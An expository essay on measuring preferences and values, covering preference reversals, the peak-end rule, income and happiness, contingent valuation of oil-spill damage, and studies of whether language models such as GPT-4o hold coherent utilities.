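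This is unusually good evidence because the people who collected it wanted the opposite result. Both sides already agreed on what a reversal was and how to record one, so they didn't need an adversarial collaboration.

### Which answer shows the preference

Knowing that reversals are real doesn't tell anyone whether the student prefers the safe bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tried to find out which of his answers was responsible. Their method was to add choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the risky one, then prices the risky bet at $7 and the safe one at $4. Now offer her $5 instead of each bet:

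- If she takes the $5 over the risky bet, her price of $7 was higher than the bet is worth to her in a choice.
- If she takes the safe bet over the $5, her price of $4 was too low by the same standard.
- If she prefers the risky bet to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the risky one, her choices go round in a circle.

Tversky and colleagues concluded that the reversal occurred mainly because people overpriced the risky bet. They attributed only about 5–10% of it to circular choices. They found a similar reversal with delayed payments, and explained both by "scale compatibility", meaning that people give more weight to amounts of money when their answer has to be an amount of money.

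*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) points out a weakness in this diagnosis. The payment scheme rewarded subjects only for putting the two bets in the right order, so they had no reason to get the exact prices right. Loomes and Pogrebna instead had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money. In their first experiment, 101 people faced each of nine sums four times. They took the value of the bet to a person to be the sum at which she was equally likely to choose the money or the bet.

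When Loomes and Pogrebna used these values instead of stated prices, only 7–10% of participants still showed reversals, and the discrepancies were small. But when the same people named prices directly, they produced the usual strong reversals.

The prices weren't random either. People who named a high price for one risky bet tended to do so for another (a correlation of 0.915), and the same was true of two similar safe bets (0.846). But the gap between a person's stated prices for the risky and safe bets was almost uncorrelated with the gap between the values inferred from her choices (0.005). Each method gives consistent results, so both would pass Regnault's test for thermometers, and Loomes and Pogrebna say their study cannot settle which one to use.

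Calling the result "overpricing" assumes that choices are the standard and prices are the mistake. Someone who trusted prices could describe the same data by saying that people choose the risky bet too rarely. Comparing the bets' average winnings doesn't show which description is right, since the experimenters deliberately made them nearly equal.

The students' own comments give a better reason to distrust the prices. One student in the real-money experiment said he hadn't been thinking about the odds when he named a price, so by his own standard he had made a mistake. But another said that a bet's worth to him changed when he considered it alone, which isn't obviously an error. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how the experimenter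 could take their points. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

### Preferences made on the spot

Perhaps neither answer reveals a preference that existed beforehand. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of eliciting them rank the same options differently. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like architecture than archaeology. On this view, people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, and the question affects the result.

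In its strongest form, this means that the student had no ranking of the two bets until he had to choose. A weaker version is that he had a rough idea of what each bet was worth, perhaps between 300 and 600 points, and the question determined where in this range he ended up. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found in *Preference Reversals* that choices involved in reversals take significantly longer than others. They explain their results by a combination of imprecise preferences and overpricing, which fits the weaker version. But students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and their ratings were as high when they went on to reverse as when they were consistent. These ratings conflict with people's hesitation, which suggests that the choices were close calls.

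The experiments are also a poor basis for claiming that all preferences are constructed. Researchers chose bets with nearly equal values because those are the bets most likely to produce reversals. Nobody would choose a guaranteed $400 over a guaranteed $4 and then put a higher price on the $4.

Experience reduces the effect. Collins and James (2015) mention a 1996 study in which the economists Cox and Grether reduced the incidence of reversals with repeated auctions. Someone who believes in underlying preferences can say that the auctions helped people discover theirs, while someone who thinks preferences are constructed can say that the auctions were another way of constructing them. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether prices settle at the same level in quite different kinds of market, much as they could compare smokers' answers after an hour with a doctor and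 after an hour with a tobacco lobbyist.

These results make it more plausible that the smoker who buys cigarettes and says she wants to quit has no settled preference. They don't show that she has none, because she has had years to think about cigarettes, whereas the students had only just seen their bets.

### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) distinguishes the value an outcome has in a decision from the value it has when someone experiences it. Asking people how an outcome feels, instead of looking at choices and prices, may not settle how good or bad it was, because a person's experience at the time can differ from her later memory of it.

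In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 men to put one hand in painfully cold water, and later the other. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still painful, but less so for most of the men. The men recorded their discomfort throughout. Some had the short trial first and others the long one.

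The experimenters then told the men they would have to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which. Of the 32 men, 22 (69%) chose the long one, as did about 80% of those whose discomfort fell during the extra 30 seconds. Most of the men therefore chose more pain over less, since the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus some more.

The explanation that Kahneman and colleagues favoured became known as the peak-end rule. It says that people's memory of how bad an experience was is close to the average of its worst moment and its last moment. How long the experience lasted makes little difference, which is called duration neglect. Here is how this works for a man who rates his pain from 0 to 10 every ten seconds (the ratings are invented):

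| Trial | Ratings | Sum of ratings | Average of worst and last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 |
| Long | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 66 | (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 |

If he wants the lower sum he should repeat the short trial, but if he goes by memory he will repeat the long one.

Later research supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports the exact peak-end formula. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found a correlation of about 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall evaluations, but the plain average of the moments correlated with those evaluations about as strongly. The length of the experience had almost no effect.

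In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tried the same thing on patients. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary examination or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. Patients who had the longer procedure rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 instead of 4.9. They were somewhat more likely to come back for another examination in later years.

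These experiments show that memory is an unreliable record of the total amount of pain, but not whether that total is what matters. Kahneman used to think it was, more or less. He proposed measuring a person's "objective happiness" by adding up how she feels from moment to moment, and he treated the men's choice as a mistake. There is a good case for this view. If someone else's hand were in the water, few of us would keep it there for an extra 30 seconds so that he would remember the trial as less painful.

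The case for memory is that the pain ends quickly, while a person may live with the memory for years. She may also care about the order in which things happen. The philosopher David Velleman has argued that a life that starts badly and improves can be better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain equally good moments. Someone who agrees might knowingly accept more total pain for a better ending.

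A useful experiment would be to show the men the record of their own ratings before they choose, and point out that the long trial includes everything in the short one. Those who switch were relying on a false belief about how much pain there was, while those who still want the long trial value something other than a smaller total. By counting each group, we would learn how often the original choice was a mistake by the chooser's own standard. The result wouldn't settle whether a doctor should go by total pain or by memory when a patient has no opinion.

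Kahneman eventually gave up the idea that only moments count. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he accepted that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want, and people want good memories and a good story as well as good moments. He changed his view of what well-being is long after the cold-water results were known.

### Whether money makes people happier

In contrast, the dispute about income and happiness came close to a resolution. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. The survey measured two things:

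- **Life evaluation.** People placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.
- **Emotional well-being.** People said yes or no to questions about whether they had felt things such as happiness, enjoyment, worry and sadness during much of the previous day.

Life evaluation kept rising with income, but emotional well-being stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. Both comparisons used the logarithm of income, so a rise from $30,000 to $60,000 counts the same as one from $60,000 to $120,000.

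In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. He used an app that asked people at random times how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Across about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, average happiness rose with the logarithm of income about as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

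Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023. They suspected that the yes-or-no questions measured unhappiness better than happiness. Most Americans say they were happy yesterday, so the questions can't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Suppose 85 out of 100 people say yes at an income of $75,000, and the same number do at $150,000. A yes-or-no question shows no improvement, even if those who said yes averaged 65 on a 100-point scale at the lower income and 70 at the higher income.

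If this was right, Killingsworth's own data should contain a plateau among the least happy people, and it did. The three researchers ranked people by happiness within each income level, then compared people of the same rank across incomes. In roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income until about $100,000 and then stopped rising. For people in the middle, it rose steadily with the logarithm of income. For the happiest 30% or so, it rose faster above $100,000. The plateau at the bottom and the acceleration at the top roughly cancelled out in the average, which is why Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

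Kahneman and Deaton had described a real pattern in unhappiness as if it applied to happiness, while Killingsworth had described the average correctly but missed the variation around it. The researchers suggest that once people have enough money, having more doesn't relieve some kinds of misery, such as grief or depression.

The two sides could resolve the dispute because they agreed on what to measure. Neither had claimed that feelings don't matter, or that only life evaluation counts. They also had a dataset detailed enough to show whether there was a plateau.

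Happiness rose only slightly with income in Killingsworth's data. The median happiness of people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by only about 5 points out of 100. The data are also correlational, and some of the correlation may exist because happy people earn more or because good health improves both income and mood.

Mikkel Bennedsen later reanalysed the app data in *Income and emotional well-being: Evidence for well-being plateauing around $200,000 per year* (2024) and argued for a plateau at a much higher income. Relatively few people earn that much, so it's hard to be confident whether the plateau exists. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth reported that very wealthy people are considerably more satisfied with their lives than people on high incomes. That finding is about life satisfaction, so it doesn't contradict a plateau in daily feelings.

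An experiment can better establish causes. *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but these gains faded by the second. This effect is weaker than one might have predicted from the correlations, though a temporary payment may not affect people the way a permanent income does.

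None of this combines life evaluation and daily feeling into one measure. Kahneman and Deaton found that income and education were more closely related to life evaluation, while health, loneliness and smoking were relatively stronger predictors of daily emotions. One person can still do better than another on one and worse on the other, as Ada, the exhausted trainee surgeon, did compared with Ben.

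### When people adapt to having little

Choices, reports and feelings can also agree and still be misleading. The fox in Aesop's fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. A woman who grew up where women could not take paid work may never apply for a job, say that she doesn't want one, and feel content at home. Li (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt that satisfying people's preferences always makes them better off, in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Adaptive preferences may differ from what the same people would want if they were rational and well informed.

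The economist Amartya Sen often used evidence from a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect little and not to complain, not because they were so much healthier. A doctor can check reports of illness by examining people, but no examination can show whether a woman who says she doesn't want a job actually wants one.

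Researchers can see what happens when a woman's options change. Suppose that 100 women say they don't want paid work, and that 60 of them take jobs after the local rules change. Their earlier statements evidently depended on the rules. Some of the 60 may have secretly wanted to work all along, but others may have acquired the desire after seeing their neighbours do it. The 40 who stayed at home might have adapted to the old rules too thoroughly to change, or they might just like being at home.

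Calling other people's preferences adaptive is also risky. People who become disabled often report being much happier than healthy people expect. They know far more about living with a disability than an observer who might dismiss their reports as adaptation, and finding new things to enjoy is a sensible response to it. Elster tried to separate sensible adjustments from adaptive preferences by asking whether the person changed what she wants deliberately or without noticing. This is partly an empirical question, and interviews over several years could help to answer it. Whether an unnoticed change makes a preference less worthy of respect is not an empirical question. Most people came to like their native food without deliberately choosing to, and that seems a poor reason to discount the preference.

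### Reasons for trusting one observable

People who favour one observable usually give a reason, and the reason often includes a factual claim that someone can test.

The usual argument for relying on choices is that people often say one thing and do another. In a famous example from 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere described travelling around the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away, but when he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that answered said no. This supports using past behaviour, rather than statements, to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour reveals what people value. A hotel clerk may have disliked Chinese guests and been too embarrassed to refuse a polite couple in person. Li notes more generally that people's circumstances, or a conflict with something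 else they value, can stop them from acting on their values. She also cites two experiments on decision-making in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

Stated prices are attractive because they put very different things on one scale. The experiments on bets are a serious problem for anyone who assumes that people will choose whatever they price higher, but less of a problem for a seller who only wants to know what price a customer will ask for.

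Some people favour moment-by-moment feelings because they think people want everything else only as a means to feeling good. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested a version of this claim in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed plenty of sleep and one paying $140,000 that didn't. People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but factors such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life and the happiness of one's family partly explained systematic exceptions. The choices were hypothetical, and people may have been wrong about what would make them happy. Even so, it seems that many people don't regard their own happiness as the only thing worth choosing. A hedonist who replies that they ought to is no longer describing what they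 value.

The cold-water experiment is strong evidence that memories and life evaluations don't accurately sum up how a person has felt. Someone might still trust them because they are the person's own judgment of her life, with whatever weight she gives to endings, achievements and other people. The experiment doesn't undermine that reason, which doesn't depend on memory being accurate.

The argument for considered judgements is that they let people correct their own mistakes, and we could have learned more about this from Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews. A student can remove a reversal by changing his choice or by changing his prices. Most students changed something when the interviewers pressed them, but the pressure makes it hard to know how much of this was reflection. An interviewer could instead point out the conflict without suggesting how to resolve it, and make clear that leaving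 it alone is fine. If nearly everyone lowered the price of the risky bet, that would be a good reason to treat the price as the error, at least for bets like these. If half changed their prices and half changed their choices, the right observable would differ from student to student.

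## What decades of tests did to the dispute over pricing nature

Economists have argued for more than thirty years about contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay to protect something with no market price. Both sides have run many experiments, but they still disagree about whether the answers measure value. The argument about income and happiness, by contrast, came close to a resolution once the two sides worked together.

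After an oil spill, fishermen can work out their losses from the price of fish, and hotels can count their empty rooms. But a woman in Ohio who never intends to visit Alaska may also care whether its seabirds live. Economists call the value she places on the birds passive-use value. It is very hard to observe, because she doesn't buy anything or travel anywhere because of them. In 1989 a US appeals court held that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive-use value, provided someone could measure it reliably.

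### From a vote to a damage figure

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe a survey they ran for the State of Alaska as it prepared to sue Exxon.

Interviewers visited a random sample of American homes and spent 40 minutes with each person, almost half of it explaining the situation with maps and photographs. They said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within five years. Then they described a plan to prevent another such spill, under which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound for ten years. They asked, in essence, "Would you vote for this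 programme if it cost your household a one-time federal tax of $60?" They gave other people a figure of $10, $30 or $120. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120.

Each person then considered a second amount, which was higher after a yes and lower after a no. Someone who would pay $60 but not $120 values the plan at something between the two. Carson and colleagues counted her at $60, the lowest figure consistent with her answers, and did the same for everyone else:

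| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Counted as | Adds to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $5 | 28.6% | $0 | $0 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $5 | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $10 | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $30 | $4.71 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $60 | $9.42 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $120 | $15.84 |
| Over $250 | 8.8% | $250 | $22.00 |

The last column adds up to about $53.60 per household, or $5.4 billion for roughly 100 million households. But a smooth curve fitted to the same answers gives a median of about $30 and an average of about $97, which would make the total $3 billion or $9.7 billion. The total therefore depends heavily on the statistical method and on the households at the top, since fewer than 9% of households account for two-fifths of the $53.60.

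Carson and colleagues tried to be cautious. For example, they treated "not sure" as a no and showed no one pictures of oiled birds. Exxon settled with the governments, so no court had to decide whether the figure was right.

### The birds in the oil ponds

Exxon had expected a survey of this kind and hired economists to examine the method. Two experts changed sides. Kevin Boyle had been working for the government's lawyers and Gardner Brown for Exxon's, but each was interested in working for the other side, and the parties released them.

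Boyle joined the team behind the best-known experiment in the dispute. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. The shoppers read that migratory birds were dying when they landed on ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. They then wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets through higher prices. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

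| Deaths prevented each year | Average payment | Median payment | Average per bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Chance could explain the differences between the payments. Exxon paid for the study, but Boyle says the company put no pressure on the team, and Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A better reason for caution is that the shoppers spent only 10 to 12 minutes on the questionnaire, and about 30% gave no usable answer.

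In a companion experiment, the team asked another 1,607 shoppers about reducing the damage from oil spills. Those who had to name an amount offered more, on average, for a programme that covered only small spills than for one that covered all spills. Of those asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who named their own amount wrote $1,000 or more.

### Buying a good feeling

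Kahneman had already found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region. In *Valuing public goods* (1992), he and Knetsch argued that people who answer such questions are stating what they would pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. If so, there is no reason for the amount to double, let alone rise a hundredfold, when the nets save a hundred times as many birds. As evidence, Kahneman and Knetsch reported that one group's ratings of how satisfying it would be to support various causes predicted how much another group would pay for them.

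The order of the questions also matters. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, people offer about as much for a small good as for a larger one that includes it. But if they have just priced the larger good, they offer much less for the small one.

In a later study, *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed people short headlines about environmental and health problems. Some people said how much they would donate towards a solution, while others rated it on an ordinary opinion scale. The two measures ranked the problems in much the same order, which suggests that a stated payment is an attitude expressed in dollars.

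Moral satisfaction is probably not the whole explanation. Baron (1996) reports 11 experiments whose results mostly didn't fit that explanation, and concludes that people attend to the type of good and neglect the amount. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* found that a psychological theory of altruism could explain what people said they would pay, except when the payment was a tax. That is some reason to ask about taxes instead of donations, as Carson and colleagues did. Bishop (2018) points out that pricing a good alone or as part of something larger also changes how people value private goods, which give nobody moral satisfaction, and does so even in experiments where people spend real money.

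Bishop's point helps defenders of contingent valuation less than it might seem to. They can say surveys are no worse than real purchases in this respect, but a critic can answer that a purchase may not reveal a settled value either. Baron rejects the explanation based on moral satisfaction but still thinks his results support the critics.

### What the NOAA panel required

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, and it asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics whether it could rely on contingent valuation. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) found the bird result hard to reconcile with consistent, rational choices. But they noted that the questionnaire had described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so people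 may have thought the programmes were essentially the same.

The panel also considered why anyone should expect rational answers. Researchers usually can't check a stated passive-use value against anything outside the survey, so the panel thought they should at least require the answers to be consistent with one another.

It recommended that researchers:

- interview a random sample of people, preferably face to face
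- ask for a vote on a specific tax, because people who name their own amount can exaggerate at no cost
- remind people of similar places that are undamaged, and of other things they could do with the money
- ask people why they voted as they did
- choose the option that gives the lower value when a choice about the design is unclear

Both sides could find support in the panel's conclusions. The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers, and would call a survey unreliable if, among other faults, the answers did not respond adequately to the scale of the damage. But a survey that met its conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", after which lawyers could argue about the figure.

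Arrow and colleagues also suggested that the two sides in a lawsuit approve the main features of a survey beforehand, if possible, and use an arbitrator or further experiments when they couldn't agree. This is close to an adversarial collaboration and would have met one of the conditions for a decisive test.

### Two tests of consistency

The requirement that answers respond to scale became known as the scope test. Suppose one random group would pay $40 on average to clean up one lake, and another would pay $60 to clean up ten. The survey passes because the second group offered more. If the second group had also offered $40, the survey would have failed.

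But economic theory doesn't determine how much more people should pay for ten lakes. If the groups were large enough to rule out chance, an average of $42 would also pass, though few people would find it reassuring. The panel asked for "adequate" responsiveness without giving a number.

Critics therefore prefer the adding-up test, which is stricter. Suppose one group offers $40 to clean up lake A. A second group is told that the government is already cleaning up lake A, and offers $30 to have lake B cleaned up too. A third group, asked about both lakes together, should offer about $70, since a household gets the same thing whether it buys A and then B or both at once. (The second group hasn't paid for lake A, so it has slightly more to spend, but this should hardly matter with such small sums.) If the third group offers only $45, the survey passes the scope test, because $45 is more than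 $40, but fails the adding-up test, because $45 is $25 short of $70.

The adding-up test also depends on more assumptions. For example, people in the second group have to believe that lake A is taken care of and leave it out of their answer.

### What later studies found

By the late 1990s, neither side denied that surveys could fail the scope test. Carson writes in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that practitioners readily concede this, and that the dispute is over whether such failures are general. The evidence has stayed mixed. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and the result of their main analysis was ambiguous.

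Researchers can compare what people say with what they do when the good is something people can buy. In a 2010 foreword to the bird study, Boyle cites a review of 28 such comparisons in which the median overstatement was 35%. But the two sides can disagree even about this kind of evidence. One team compared stated and real purchases of strawberries and found no significant difference. Critics, including the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, reanalysed the data and found that the survey overestimated demand by as much as 50%.

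The two sides published opposite verdicts in 2012. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, wrote that he had once thought the method dubious but now thought it hopeless. He believes people often have no stable preference to report and invent their answers on the spot. He would give such studies "zero weight in public decision-making" until their long-standing problems are solved, and would leave decisions to the political process or to trustees who work out the cost of restoring the damage. Carson replied in the same journal that most of these studies inform public policy rather than lawsuits. If nobody puts a value on a wilderness, he argued, officials who weigh costs against benefits will in effect count it as zero.

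In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman's criticisms but claimed only that the debate was still open. Whitehead (2013), one of those colleagues, said that studies tend to pass scope tests and that the adding-up test isn't a definitive test of validity.

Meanwhile, the American government had used the method on a much larger spill, when NOAA and other trustees commissioned a national survey after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*, report that the survey supports spending $17.2 billion to prevent the same damage again, or very roughly $150 for each American household. They paid close attention to whether people could make an informed choice, whether they found the prevention programme plausible, and whether they voted on the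 basis of the damage and the tax. The survey was therefore the kind of study the NOAA panel had asked for. It can't show that $17.2 billion is the right figure, because there is still nothing to compare it with. BP had also settled with the governments by the time the paper appeared.

The argument over adding up has lasted even longer. Desvousges and two colleagues ran an adding-up test in 2015 that went against contingent valuation, and Whitehead criticised it. They replied in 2020 that he had made 12 mistakes. Whitehead (2024) admits one, says correcting it changes nothing, and defends the other 11 as mostly standard practice.

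Governments have used these surveys without waiting for the dispute to be settled. A guide from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes thousands of studies and widespread use in policy, but still calls the method controversial. In the United States, an executive order of January 2025 restored the 2003 version of the government's guidance on analysing regulations. That version allows agencies to use these surveys, but tells them to take more care than with studies of actual behaviour and to check that answers vary with the scope of what is being valued.

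### Why the tests did not end the dispute

A theory makes predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, so when a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't show whether the theory or an assumption is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The bird study's prediction that people would pay more to save more birds depended on at least four assumptions, and there were reasons to doubt each one.

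| Assumption | Reason to doubt it |
| --- | --- |
| The versions described clearly different programmes | "Much less than 1%" and "about 2%" may both sound negligible |
| People answered the question on the page | In early trials, many people estimated what the programme would cost |
| More birds saved means more value | Some people may care only that no species dies out |
| People have a value to report | They may make one up when someone asks |

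Defenders of the method tended to blame the first two assumptions, and Hausman blames the last. Blaming the third is unconvincing here, because someone who cares only about extinction should have paid nothing to save 2,000 common birds.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is reasonable if it leads to a new test. A researcher could, for instance, repeat the bird study without the percentages. Payments that rose with the number of birds would support the defenders' explanation, while flat payments would count against it. Defenders did later design better surveys. But the critics could just as reasonably raise their standards, since passing the scope test with $42 for ten lakes doesn't show much. Neither side had said beforehand which result would make it abandon its position.

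The money at stake probably made the dispute harder to settle. Alaska paid for one of the main studies and Exxon for another. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* lists Desvousges, Hausman and Kahneman among those who testified to the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. These ties don't make their experiments wrong, but people with clients in a lawsuit have little reason to concede a point.

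The two sides also meant different things by "value". To an economist, the value of the birds to a woman is the amount of other things she would give up to save them, so it should normally rise with the number of birds. If she offers $80 to save 2,000 birds and $80 to save 200,000, a critic will say that she has expressed an attitude rather than a value. Someone else could say that her concern about birds dying in oil is itself the value, and that the mistake was to expect a price for each bird. Her answer is of some use to a government that wants to know whether the public would support putting nets over the ponds, but of very little use to a court that has to decide how much Exxon owes for a given number of birds.

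Better data on what a person would actually pay would not remove this disagreement. Suppose experiments showed that she would pay $80 in cash, $70 of it for the pleasure of doing something good. Arrow and colleagues thought such a payment might be real but not something a polluter should have to compensate. On that view her loss is $10, while on a purely behavioural view it is $80.

Researchers face a similar choice between asking people what they would pay to prevent a spill and asking what they would accept to put up with one. The panel regarded the second question as the correct measure of damage that has already happened, but recommended the first because people give unrealistically high answers to the second and the panel preferred to err on the low side. Hausman considers the large gap between the two kinds of answer a persistent problem with the method. The choice depends partly on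 whether the public already has a right to a clean sea, which a survey cannot determine.

### What the tests did settle

The experiments did change how researchers work. Few now ask people to name an amount, a common format when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Both sides accept that people tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical questions, and researchers have found ways to reduce this, such as reminding people of their budgets. They also know that people who are given a vague description of a programme may value something else. Boyle gives the bird study some of the credit for these improvements, although the researchers who had to make them disliked it.

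Some of the agreed remedies have problems of their own. Yes-or-no questions make it harder to exaggerate on purpose, but too many people still say yes to very large amounts. Boyle describes a shift towards surveys in which each person compares several programmes of different sizes. People respond more to scale when they can see the alternatives, but they may also overstate what they would pay by a wider margin. The panel had rejected a similar idea, asking each person about spills of several sizes, because it would force the answers to look consistent.

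Boyle also argues that the 35% overstatement makes the method more acceptable in American courts, which want evidence to have a known error rate. But the figure comes from things people can actually pay for. Applying it to seabirds that nobody can buy assumes people exaggerate by about as much in both cases, and nobody can check this directly.

Arrow and colleagues proposed a partial check: asking people how they would vote on a real local tax and comparing their answers with the referendum result. Close matches would be good evidence that people vote as they say they will, but would not satisfy a critic who thinks that voters, too, may be expressing an attitude.

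## Whether language models have stable values to measure

Repeating a national survey about seabirds is slow and expensive, and people who answered the first one may remember what they said. With a language model, researchers can ask the same question thousands of times at little cost, clear its memory after each answer, and change one word at a time. They still disagree about whether language models have values, so cheap, repeatable experiments are probably not enough to end a dispute about values, although they have ruled out some of the simpler answers.

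### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that language models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. They described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

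To turn these choices into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a language model picks x over y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the language model should pick x with probability Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79. If both standard deviations doubled, the probability would fall to Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.66, although the means were the same. The means are the value model here, and the noise is part of the choice rule.

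No set of means can fit circular choices, such as choosing a kayak over a horse, a horse over $10, and $10 over a kayak. A model that chose at random would produce circles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues found circles in less than 1% of sets for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices held back from the fitting, more accurately for larger models.

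In other tests, the utility that larger models gave to a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", though the models still often named something else.

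The most striking results were exchange rates. The researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. They report that for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one Japanese life had the same utility as roughly ten American lives.

A modest tendency in the model's choices can produce such an extreme-sounding exchange rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2 for both countries and the combined noise is 1. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life if b is higher for Japan by 0.2 × ln(10) ≈ 0.46. With that gap, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only Φ(0.46) ≈ 68% of the time. Halving the gap to 0.23 would lower the exchange rate from 10 to about 3.

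### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o seemed to value lives unequally because it had no neutral option. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. The first had four points and forced it to favour one country, while the second added "No preference" in the middle. If GPT-4o really valued some lives more, it should have still favoured them on the second scale. It favoured some countries on the four-point scale but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

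Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are mostly constructed in response to how researchers ask. But Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the same model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright. They had also considered indifference. A model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome comes first, and averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, so this kind of indifference shouldn't make one country win consistently. On their account, the neutral answer could be a polite denial learned in training, while the forced choices show the bias.

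It is hard to say which answer reveals the value, as it was for the students who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. But researchers could learn more by offering GPT-4o a choice between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, with "No preference" available. The model should save the ten if it values lives equally, but be close to indifferent if the exchange rate is right.

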